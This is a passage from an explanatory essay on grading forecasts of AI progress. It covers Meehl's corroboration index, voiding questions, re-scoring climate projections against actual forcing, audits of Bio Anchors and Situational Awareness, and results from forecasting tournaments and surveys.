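Experts whose forecasts had failed were more likely to use these defences than experts whose forecasts had succeeded. The defences may still be true, since even a well-calibrated forecaster who gives 90% to each of ten independent events should expect about one miss. But if the probabilities were right, four or more misses would happen only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is a poor explanation for that many.

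Only the first two defences rely on a ceteris paribus clause. Both are much more credible if the forecaster named the condition or shock in advance, because a forecaster who looks for a disturbance after a failure will nearly always find one. Similarly, in a murder case, Mortera and Thompson gave a guilty defendant only a 5% chance of blaming a Samoan if he hadn't heard about the DNA report, but a 100% chance if he knew that it pointed to one. These numbers are their own judgments, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI forecasters.

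### Credit from earlier successes

A forecaster who has no proof of a disturbance may still want to keep the theory while looking for one. Meehl's *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) gives a rule for when this is reasonable, building on Lakatos's distinction between a theory's "hard core" and a "protective belt" of less important assumptions. After a failure, scientists can keep the core and blame an assumption in the belt. Meehl thought this was worth the trouble only if the theory already had "money in the bank", meaning a record of predictions that would have been very unlikely to come true without the theory.

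Meehl illustrates this with weather forecasts. A theory that correctly predicts only that it will rain sometime next April deserves almost no credit. It deserves more if it correctly names the five rainy days, and a great deal if it also gives the amount of rain on each. A precise enough forecast can earn credit even if it narrowly misses.

The formula for failed forecasts shows why a good record matters. Suppose two theories both fail a test whose conditions had a 90% chance of holding. The first theory had odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. It could have reached those from even odds by correctly predicting, with certainty, two independent outcomes that each had a baseline probability of one third. The failure cuts its odds to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. The second theory had no record and started at even odds, so its probability falls to 9%.

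The failure also raises the probability that some condition did not hold. For the first theory, that probability rises from 10% to 53%, so it makes sense for a grader to look for such a condition. For the second, it rises only to 18%, so the theory itself is probably wrong.

Astronomers used this kind of defence twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, blamed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later blamed another unseen planet for irregularities in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without an extra planet. Newton's theory had an excellent record, so looking for a disturbance was reasonable both times. But a good record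 justifies only the search, and the forecaster still has to find a disturbance.

Meehl also adopts Lakatos's standards for a good repair. The change should follow from the theory's own ideas, lead to new predictions, and pass new tests. Suppose an AI forecaster blames a missed target on a shortage of electricity. If that is right, companies with plenty of power should have kept pace, and the others should catch up once new power plants open. Both claims are testable. If the forecaster blames electricity one year, a lack of skilled staff the next and regulators the year after, and never makes a new prediction, the theory is in decline. Meehl says that adjusting an assumption only for the case that went wrong is like gerrymandering.

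He gave no strict rules for deciding which assumption to blame, and he was pessimistic about how scientists behave in practice. He observed that psychologists rarely refute a weak theory, and instead amend it repeatedly until they lose interest.

Under Meehl's rule, few theories of AI progress have a record strong enough to justify much leniency when a forecast fails. Their successes are few, often correlated, and often predictable by extending an existing trend. If a theory fails before it has built up a record, the successes its supporters expect later can't excuse the failure.

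### Giving credit for a near miss

To put a number on a theory's record, Meehl proposed an index that rewards both precision and accuracy. Hogarty, in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, describes it as the precision of the prediction multiplied by how close the data came to it. Nalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, gives the formulas:

index = closeness × intolerance

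closeness = 1 − (deviation / range)

intolerance = 1 − (tolerance / range)

The range is the width of the set of values that were plausible before the test. The tolerance is the width of the interval the theory allows, so a theory with high intolerance allows only a narrow interval and makes a precise prediction. The deviation is the distance from the observed value to the nearest edge of that interval, and it is zero if the value falls inside.

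Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. One theory predicts a value above 0, and another predicts a value from 0.1 to 0.3. The observed value is 0.4.

| Prediction | Tolerance | Intolerance | Deviation | Closeness | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

The failed prediction scores much higher than the successful one, whereas a simple count of hits and misses would rank them the other way round. The higher score is sensible here because the failed prediction was close to the actual value. The successful one took little risk, since half of all the possible values were above 0.

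But the index scores precise predictions too highly when they are badly wrong. If the observed value had been −0.7, the second prediction would have had the wrong sign and missed by 0.8, yet it would still have scored 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than the vague prediction can score. Nalborczyk mentions that Meehl also rescaled the index so that a weak directional prediction gets 0 instead of 0.5, but rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores.

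The index also rewards false precision. Suppose a forecaster considers every value from −1 to 1 equally likely. An honest forecast of the whole range has an intolerance of 0 and therefore scores 0, but a forecast of exactly 0 has an expected score of 0.75. Unlike the Brier and logarithmic scores, the index isn't proper, so a grader who has probabilities should use one of those scores instead.

Another objection is that the grader chooses the range. According to Nalborczyk, the limits can come from the definition of a scale, from physical facts or from background knowledge, which leaves a lot of room for choice. If the grader in the example decides that negative values were never plausible, the range shrinks from 2 to 1. The score for "above 0" then drops from 0.50 to 0, and the score for "0.1 to 0.3" drops from 0.855 to 0.72, even though the forecasts and the result are the same.

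The choice of range matters just as much for AI benchmarks. Suppose a forecaster predicts a top score of 80% to 85% and the result is 88%. With a range of 0% to 100%, the index is 0.92. But if the record was already 70% at the time of the forecast, the top score could not end up lower. With a range of 70% to 100%, the index is 0.75. Some measures, such as METR's time horizons, have no upper limit, so any range for them is partly arbitrary.

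A grader who uses the index should therefore fix the range before the outcome is known and report the result for at least one other reasonable range. The index works best for roughly comparing theories whose supporters gave intervals without probabilities. Nalborczyk notes that Meehl would average the index over a theory's tests and report that average with the number of tests, so that readers don't mistake one lucky forecast for a long record.

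### Help that nobody foresaw

A grader who excuses failed forecasts because conditions changed must also disregard successes that resulted from the change. Suppose someone forecast that Anthropic would not offer the most capable model on the market at the end of June 2026, because a rival would overtake it. If no rival did, but the withdrawal that followed the export controls left another company's model in first place, the forecast came true but is no evidence for the forecaster's theory.

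Outside factors can also make a forecast come true, and this can be harder to notice. Someone might forecast a benchmark score on the theory that computing power drives progress. If computing power then stops growing and an unexpected new algorithm raises the score to the forecast level, the forecast is correct, but mostly for reasons outside the theory. A grader could also find that the score was inflated because test questions had leaked into a model's training data. Meehl thought that about half of the ten problems he listed in psychological research made good theories look bad, and most of the others made poor theories look good.

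Excusing only the failures can make a worthless theory look successful. Suppose a forecaster with no skill answers ten independent questions at even odds and gets five right, for a p-value of 0.62. If a grader throws out three of the misses because conditions changed, the record becomes five out of seven. If the grader throws out all five misses, the record becomes five out of five, the apparent p-value falls to 0.031, and the forecaster passes.

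Forecasters have much more reason to mention bad luck than good luck, so a grader can't rely on them to report both. It is fairer to have someone who doesn't know the outcomes decide whether the conditions held for each question. The grader then removes every question where the conditions didn't hold, whether the forecast succeeded or failed.

This procedure discards outcomes, which are already scarce. If conditions changed for four of the ten questions, only six remain, and with even odds on each, the forecaster would have to get all six right to pass. Where possible, it may be better to keep the questions and adjust the forecasts numerically for the change in conditions.

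## How can a forecast be scored after conditions have changed?

Suppose a forecaster says an index of AI capabilities will rise by 15 points over the next year, assuming developers quadruple the computing power (compute) they use to train their best models. Compute then grows only 2.5-fold, and the index rises by 10 points. The forecast was wrong, but the theory behind it may still be right, because compute grew less than the forecaster assumed.

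A grader can respond in four ways.

| Method | What the grader does | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Score as stated | Compares the outcome with the published number | 5 points too high |
| Void | Drops the question | No score |
| Put in the real conditions | Works out what the theory implies for 2.5-fold growth | 9.9 expected, 10 observed |
| Split the error | Divides the miss among the things that caused it | Compute −5.1, everything else +0.1 |

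The 9.9 comes from a relation between compute and the index. Suppose the forecaster wrote down in advance that every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so each is worth 7.5 points, and 2.5-fold growth is 1.32 doublings:

expected rise = 7.5 × log₂(2.5) = 9.9

The case is invented, but its growth rate is realistic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, although chip sales don't directly measure the compute used to train one model.

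### Scoring the forecast as stated

The simplest method counts any error caused by the changed condition as the forecaster's error. This suits anyone who had to act on the forecast, because the error affects them whatever its cause. For example, a company that planned its products around a 15-point rise still has the wrong plans if the forecast missed because of compute.

A probability published without conditions can still be scored after conditions change, because it should already allow for that possibility. Suppose a forecaster thinks an index has a 90% chance of rising at least 12 points if compute quadruples and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and that quadrupling is 70% likely. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. If the forecaster publishes 90% instead and the index rises by only 10 points, the Brier score is 0.81 rather than 0.48. The extra penalty is fair because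 the forecaster ignored a 30% chance that compute wouldn't quadruple.

This method is a poor test of the theory, though, because either a bad relation or a bad guess about compute can alone cause a 5-point miss. Two errors can also cancel and produce an accurate forecast, as they did in some early climate models.

### Voiding the question

Sometimes a question goes unscored because the thing it asks about no longer exists. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk from medium to high by the end of the year, and the median answer was 40%. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories in April, and the question went unscored.

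Three similar questions on other risks did resolve. The median forecasts for higher ratings were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score of those medians was 0.258. A strict grader could have marked persuasion "no", since the rating never reached high, and the average over four questions would have been 0.233. If OpenAI had kept the category and raised the rating, the four-question average would have been 0.283. With so few questions, the decision to void one affects the average score about as much as any of the forecasts does.

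Voiding questions biases the scores unless it is unrelated to how the questions would have turned out. Suppose a survey asks 100 questions about whether a company will raise a risk rating, and 50 of the ratings are on course to rise. In 20 of those 50 cases, the company scraps the category, perhaps to avoid publishing an alarming rating. No company scraps it in the other 50 cases. After the grader voids the 20 questions, 30 of the remaining 80 ratings rise, or 37.5% rather than 50%.

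A forecaster who correctly said 50% every time scores 0.25 on the remaining questions. One who always said 37.5% gets a better score on them, 0.234, but would have scored worse on all 100, at 0.266. This can happen without anyone cheating. For example, a benchmark's makers might retire it because the best systems have nearly solved it. Voiding questions about its final score would then remove mostly cases of fast progress.

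Voiding also changes what a forecaster should report. Someone who understands the pattern above should report 37.5%, the chance of a rise given that the question is not voided. But readers of the survey probably want the chance of a rise whether or not the question is voided.

A grader has to void a conditional forecast if its condition is never met, and a prediction market would refund the bets. For other questions, the organisers should list the grounds for voiding before the survey opens. If a question becomes unusable for a reason not on the list, they can publish the result both with and without it.

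### Putting the real conditions into the model

Climate scientists have the best-developed example of re-scoring old forecasts using the conditions that actually occurred. A climate model turns a future path of greenhouse gases and other influences into a future path of temperature. If the temperature forecast fails, the physics or the assumed path was wrong. According to RealClimate (2019), some old models assumed that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million by 2020. Their temperature forecasts would have been wrong even with perfect physics.

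Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections that scientists had published between 1970 and 2001. They judged each one twice. In the ordinary test, they compared the projected warming per decade with the observed warming from publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. In the other, they compared warming per unit of forcing, which is the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre:

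implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, so the result is the warming a doubling would cause at that rate. They calculated it for each model from the forcing used in that model, and for the real world from estimates of the actual forcing. They called a projection consistent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between model and observation included zero.

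Eight of the 17 projections assumed forcing that was clearly too strong or too weak. Ten were consistent with observations on the ordinary test, and 14 were consistent on the test against forcing.

| | Consistent against forcing | Inconsistent against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| **Consistent over time** | 9 | 1 |
| **Inconsistent over time** | 5 | 2 |

Hausfather and colleagues gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match with the observations and anything below 0 is worse than forecasting no change. The five projections that failed the first test but passed the second also scored higher on the second, so a more lenient test doesn't fully explain why they passed. Uncertainty about past forcing does, however, make the second test lenient for some projections.

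Across all 17, however, the average skill was 0.69 on both tests. Re-scoring helped some projections and hurt others.

| Projection | Skill over time | Skill against forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Hansen 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

Scenario B comes from a 1988 paper by the climate scientist James Hansen, who called it perhaps the most plausible of three. It overestimated later warming by about 54%, and critics have cited it as proof that climate models exaggerate. But its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because it overestimated methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's warming per unit of forcing was still about a fifth too high. The projection passes because that error is within the uncertainty of the observations.

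Mitchell's 1970 projection had the second-best score on the ordinary test but failed the test that adjusts for forcing. Like several models of the time, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. These errors offset each other on the ordinary test, so a grader who re-scores only the forecasts that fail that test would miss them.

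Scenario C shows a limit of the method. It came from the same model as Scenarios A and B, so if the correction worked perfectly, all three should have got the same verdict. But Scenario C assumed drastic cuts in emissions, with forcing roughly flat after 2000. The formula treats warming as proportional to forcing, but oceans respond slowly, so temperature keeps rising for a while after forcing levels off. The correction works when the real conditions differ modestly from the assumed ones. When they differ greatly, a grader needs to rerun the whole model instead of using a simple ratio.

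The IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, a chart in its Sixth Assessment Report, makes the same two comparisons. The second is acceptable because climate models represent physics, while emissions depend on economies, technology and politics, which climate scientists never claimed to predict.

Climate models can be scored using actual emissions because, over a few decades, warming has had little effect on emissions. AI progress, however, has a large effect on how much compute companies buy, because impressive models attract investors. If a theory only links compute to capability, a grader can still score it using the actual amount of compute. If it also includes the claim that each advance will fund the next, the growth of compute is one of its predictions, and a grader should score it too.

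### Splitting the error among the drivers

A forecast built from several drivers, such as spending and chip prices, gives more to check to the grader, who can compare each driver's assumed growth rate with public data years before the final date.

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, is the best-known forecast of this kind. It made several guesses at how much compute it would take to train an AGI, based on comparisons such as the human brain. It then estimated how fast "effective compute" was growing, meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Combining the two gave a median date for AGI in the early 2050s.

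Most forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared the report's assumptions with data from Epoch AI to find out what went wrong, drawing on an earlier report card by John Crox. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how quickly compute would get cheaper, but she ignored the trend towards longer training runs. Her biggest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, when it turned out to be about 200%.

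Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so errors in their growth rates multiply. Compute grew about 3.6-fold a year and algorithms became about 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grew almost 11-fold a year. With Cotra's 30% for annual algorithmic progress, it would have grown 4.7-fold. If growth is constant, correcting that figure alone cuts a 33-year wait starting in 2020 to about 21 years and moves the forecast from 2053 to 2041. The full model is more complicated, but this rough calculation suggests that the algorithmic error explains much of the miss, though perhaps not all of it, since Alexander thinks even 2043 now looks late.

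The error can also be traced to how Cotra estimated algorithmic progress. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She then lowered that rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as AGI. Later research found that measured progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones, and that the difference can be tenfold.

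One of Alexander's readers objected to blaming a single parameter, because social pressure might have more or less fixed the answer. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the reader suggested, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's comments that the data had left Cotra little freedom, and that looking into the details had made him doubt the social pressure theory. The reader pointed out that when Cotra later shortened her timelines, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she did have other ways to reach an earlier date.

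Neither of them can prove the point from one forecast, but the objection identifies a real weakness. A driver audit corrects one assumption and treats the others as fixed, which is fair only if the forecaster chose each assumption separately, without looking at the result.

An audit can also leave out parts of a forecast. Another reader, David Schneider-Joseph, noted that Cotra had estimated how far AI algorithms fall short of the brain partly by comparing machines with living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. As Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* records, these comparisons would have given almost the same answer twenty years earlier or later, although AI algorithms changed enormously over that time. Nobody can check the estimate against data until someone builds an AGI, so a report card on growth rates leaves it out.

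Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* can be scored the same way. It forecast that compute and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about 3.2-fold a year, with a similar gain from "unhobbling", which covers improvements such as better training after the main run and access to tools. Public data up to June 2025 fit all three rates, but they also fit algorithmic gains of anywhere from 1.6-fold to 6.3-fold a year and unhobbling gains of 1.6-fold to 7.9-fold. A forecast of 2-fold or 5-fold for either would therefore have passed as well.

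The physical drivers were easier to check, but a single overall verdict would have hidden a difference between spending and cluster size. Big technology companies were spending about as much on data centres as the essay implied, but the largest cluster of chips working on a single training run had between 100,000 and 150,000 chips, while the essay's trend implied about 300,000.

Algorithmic progress is the hardest driver to score because nobody observes it directly. Researchers usually infer it from how much more models have improved than their compute alone would explain, so any error in the assumed effect of compute carries over into the estimate for algorithms. Estimates therefore differ. Alexander uses 3-fold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 6-fold. The categories also overlap, since a new training technique might count as a better algorithm or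 as unhobbling, and a careless auditor might count it as both.

### Fixing the relation beforehand

In the invented case, the theory scored almost perfectly once the grader put in the real figure for compute. This score is fair only because the forecaster had already committed to equal gains for every doubling. Other relations also give 15 points for fourfold growth, but they can give different results for the real figure.

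| Relation | Rise expected from 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same number of points | 9.9 |
| Points are proportional to the growth multiple | 9.4 |
| Points are proportional to the compute added | 7.5 |

The original forecast of "15 points if compute quadruples" doesn't specify the relation between compute and points, so it can't be re-scored on its own. A forecaster who chooses the relation after seeing the index could claim success with any result from 7 to 10.

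Even a relation fixed in advance may get little support from the result. Suppose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The outcome of 10 is then 4 times as probable under an expected rise of 9.9 as under the published 15, but only 1.4 times as probable as under 7.5. A rival who had predicted a rise of 10 points every year, regardless of compute, would have done just as well as the theory. The grader should recalculate the baseline, like the forecast, using the actual compute figure. A baseline that doesn't depend on compute keeps its original prediction.

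The index also has to be calculated independently of the relation. If its makers had used training compute to calculate it, the test would be partly circular. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts many benchmarks on one scale without assuming how capability depends on compute or time, so a grader can use its results for this kind of test.

A new driver can break a relation that used to work. When lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI. Since then developers have relied more and more on later stages, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with their scores on Anthropic's version of the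 Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost identical in pretraining but 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 did best in pretraining and still scored below o1 and o3. A theory that tied capability to pretraining alone would have failed here even if the grader had known every input exactly. Correcting for changed conditions can't fix this, because the theory omits a driver of capability, and a fair grader would count that omission as an error in the theory.

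### Conditions that outsiders can't see

A climate scientist who re-scores an old projection can look up measured concentrations of carbon dioxide, but the equivalent data for AI, such as the compute used to train models, is mostly secret. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and said that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high.

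This matters much less if the error is steady. If outsiders always guess three times the true figure, they still get the growth rate right, which is what most of these corrections use. But suppose that in the invented case the public estimate was twice the true compute at the start of the year and four times at the end. True compute then grew 1.25-fold rather than the apparent 2.5-fold, and for that growth the relation implies a rise of 2.4 points. The index rose by 10, so the theory would have failed to predict most of the rise, even though it seemed accurate to within a tenth of a point.

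Kaplan's disclosure therefore also affects the driver audits. If outsiders have overestimated the growth of compute, they have credited compute with gains that came from better algorithms, and Cotra's error on algorithms was larger than it looks. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have produced most of the recent gains.

Access to a company doesn't fully solve the problem. In autumn 2026 METR sent evaluators into Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic has since begun to publish some figures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier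 labs* proposes regular reports on how much AI research is done by AI systems and how the company divides its compute. Regular reports from several companies would let graders correct forecasts with real inputs. For now, a grader should re-score the forecast using a range of inputs. If compute in the invented case grew between 2-fold and 3-fold, the relation implies a rise of 7.5 to 11.9 points, so a result of 10 is compatible with the relation but only weakly supports it.

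### A conditional forecast is not a causal claim

The forecast "If compute quadruples, the index will rise by 15 points" is only about what will happen in futures where compute quadruples. It sounds like a claim about the effect of compute, but those futures may differ from the others in more than compute.

An Astral Codex Ten post on AI forecasters gives an example about elections. Suppose someone asks in 2025 whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may well be yes. But voters might elect the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and the slump might continue. The forecast would then be correct, but it wouldn't show whether electing Democrats harms the economy.

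Forecasts conditional on compute have the same problem. Imagine 100 possible futures, half of them with a breakthrough in algorithms. Breakthroughs encourage companies to invest, so they quadruple their compute in 40 of the 50 futures with a breakthrough and in only 10 of the 50 without one. Suppose the index rises by 15 points if and only if there is a breakthrough, so compute has no effect on it. A forecaster who gives a 15-point rise an 80% chance if compute quadruples and a 20% chance if it doesn't is perfectly calibrated. But if a government believed the forecast and paid for every company to quadruple its compute, the rise would happen in 50% of futures, the same as if the government had done nothing.

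The distinction matters for re-scoring because a relation that holds when companies choose their own compute may not hold when something else changes it. If compute grew only 2.5-fold because investors had lost interest, good researchers may have left too, and the index could rise by less than 9.9 points. If export controls were the reason, the same researchers may have worked harder on efficiency, and the index could rise by more. A grader should therefore ask why compute growth changed before putting the actual figure into a model. Climate scientists can mostly skip this step because they know from physics how forcing affects temperature.

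A forecaster can get closer to a causal claim by adding conditions, such as compute quadrupling without a breakthrough. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, far too many for people to forecast but manageable for an AI system. Checking the answers is harder, since nobody can observe the futures that didn't happen. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Skill at Freeciv may not carry over to the real world, but the test would at least show whether AI forecasters can tell a conditional question from a causal one.

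### Letting language models derive the forecasts

Most theorists never write down what their theory implies under each possible set of conditions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who catalogued experts' excuses, has suggested that language models could do this for them. His examples come from world politics, where grand theories also depend on other things being equal.

Marginal Revolution's *Tetlock on Testing Grand Theories with AI* quotes the proposal. A language model would first learn to represent a school of thought, such as John Mearsheimer's neorealism, well enough that Mearsheimer accepts the imitation. It would have to reproduce both his published arguments and claims he never made but would agree with. Tetlock would begin with questions about alternative histories, such as how likely neorealists would have considered Russian expansion if someone less ruthless than Putin had succeeded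 Yeltsin. Such questions reveal the assumptions that connect a theory to a forecast. Once each school is satisfied, the model would produce the school's conditional forecasts for 2025 to 2050, which the school would also have to approve. Tetlock would then ask models to combine the best parts of all the schools into something that forecasts better than any of them.

The middle step of the plan is the useful one for theories of AI progress. A language model could work out what AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology each imply if compute grows 2-fold, 4-fold or 6-fold, and the people behind each theory could correct and sign the list before the outcome is known. This would fix in advance, with little effort, what each theory predicts at each level of compute growth. The historical part of the plan is weaker because a language model asked to reason as a neorealist did in 1990 was trained on accounts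 of the Soviet Union's collapse, so its forecasts may be more accurate than a neorealist's would have been at the time.

There is also reason to doubt that current models can do the job. About a year before Alexander's post on AI forecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute found that these forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute's experts also told Alexander that when someone tells an AI forecaster to adopt the view that AI will advance very fast, it simply raises its estimates on every question about AI, without working out what the view implies. A list produced that way would make rival theories look like faster and slower versions of one another, so the theorists would have to do most of the correcting themselves.

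## What have tournaments and surveys shown about forecasts of AI?

Tournaments and surveys provide most of the AI forecasts that a grader can score without guessing what the forecaster meant, because the organisers write the questions and settlement rules in advance. Many people also answer the same questions at about the same time. The results so far show that most forecasters underestimated AI progress, but are much weaker evidence about whose theory of AI is right.

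### An early record from Metaculus

Metaculus reviewed all the settled questions in its AI categories, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about quantities or dates. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's combined forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Critics had called the forecasts "near chance", partly because of a score of 0.237 on a small subset of the questions. Metaculus replied that nobody can score well on questions that are truly uncertain. In its simulations, which assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

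The simulation shows that the score is consistent with good forecasting, but always answering 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If 30% of such questions turn out "yes", someone who always says 30% scores 0.21 without knowing anything about the individual questions. On questions about quantities, the baseline for the community's forecasts was a flat distribution, which is also weak. The record is now mainly of historical interest, since Metaculus compiled it before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed, and many of its questions were about funding, laws or the popularity of research fields.

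### Four surprises from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, comparing superforecasters with experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The 169 participants went through four stages and, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, had incentives both to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on October 31, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

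By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute highlights four AI results that surprised both groups. Three are scores on benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is the gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table gives the probability each group assigned to each result.

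| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

All four ratios favour the experts. If the outcomes were independent, a grader could multiply them:

2.30 × 3.47 × 2.16 × 3.74 ≈ 65

A reader who had trusted the two groups equally would then favour the experts by 65 to 1.

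But the outcomes were hardly independent, because all four depended on how much language models improved after 2022. If that one cause decided all four, they count as only one outcome, and the ratio is between about 2 and 4. Suppose AI could win gold only if the other three results also happened. The chance of all four is then the same as the chance of gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, so the ratio is 3.7. Averaging the four ratios, which is valid however the outcomes are related, gives 2.9.

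The right figure is probably between these extremes and 65. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of outcomes is 1.6. Scaling the evidence down in proportion gives a rough estimate of 5 for the ratio, much lower than the 65 that comes from assuming independence.

The experts also did badly, though less badly than the superforecasters. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probabilities imply a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, compared with about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

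### The tournament's other questions

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

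Climate technology is one area where the superforecasters were closer than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million.

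So the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only in AI. They may have understood AI better. But experts may also tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred. We can't tell which explanation is right from four related outcomes.

Individuals in the tournament failed to beat either a forecast of "no change" or one that simply extended the past trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but none that it beat the extended trend.

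The Forecasting Research Institute found that the accuracy of participants' short-run forecasts had close to zero correlation with their views about risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The experts' lead on AI therefore doesn't show that their median estimate of the chance of extinction, 3%, is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A real link could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to be significant. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, the measured correlation will be about half the true one. A true correlation of 0.3 would then go undetected about half the time. Still, short-run accuracy in the tournament so far gives no reason to choose 3% over 0.38%, or the reverse.

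More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour. The likelier result is that he doesn't, which would be weak evidence for the superforecasters, with a ratio of only 1.09 in their favour.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

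The website AI Digest surveyed people for forecasts of AI in 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that 421 people took part between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The organisers found most of them through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior, with bold views. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

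| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

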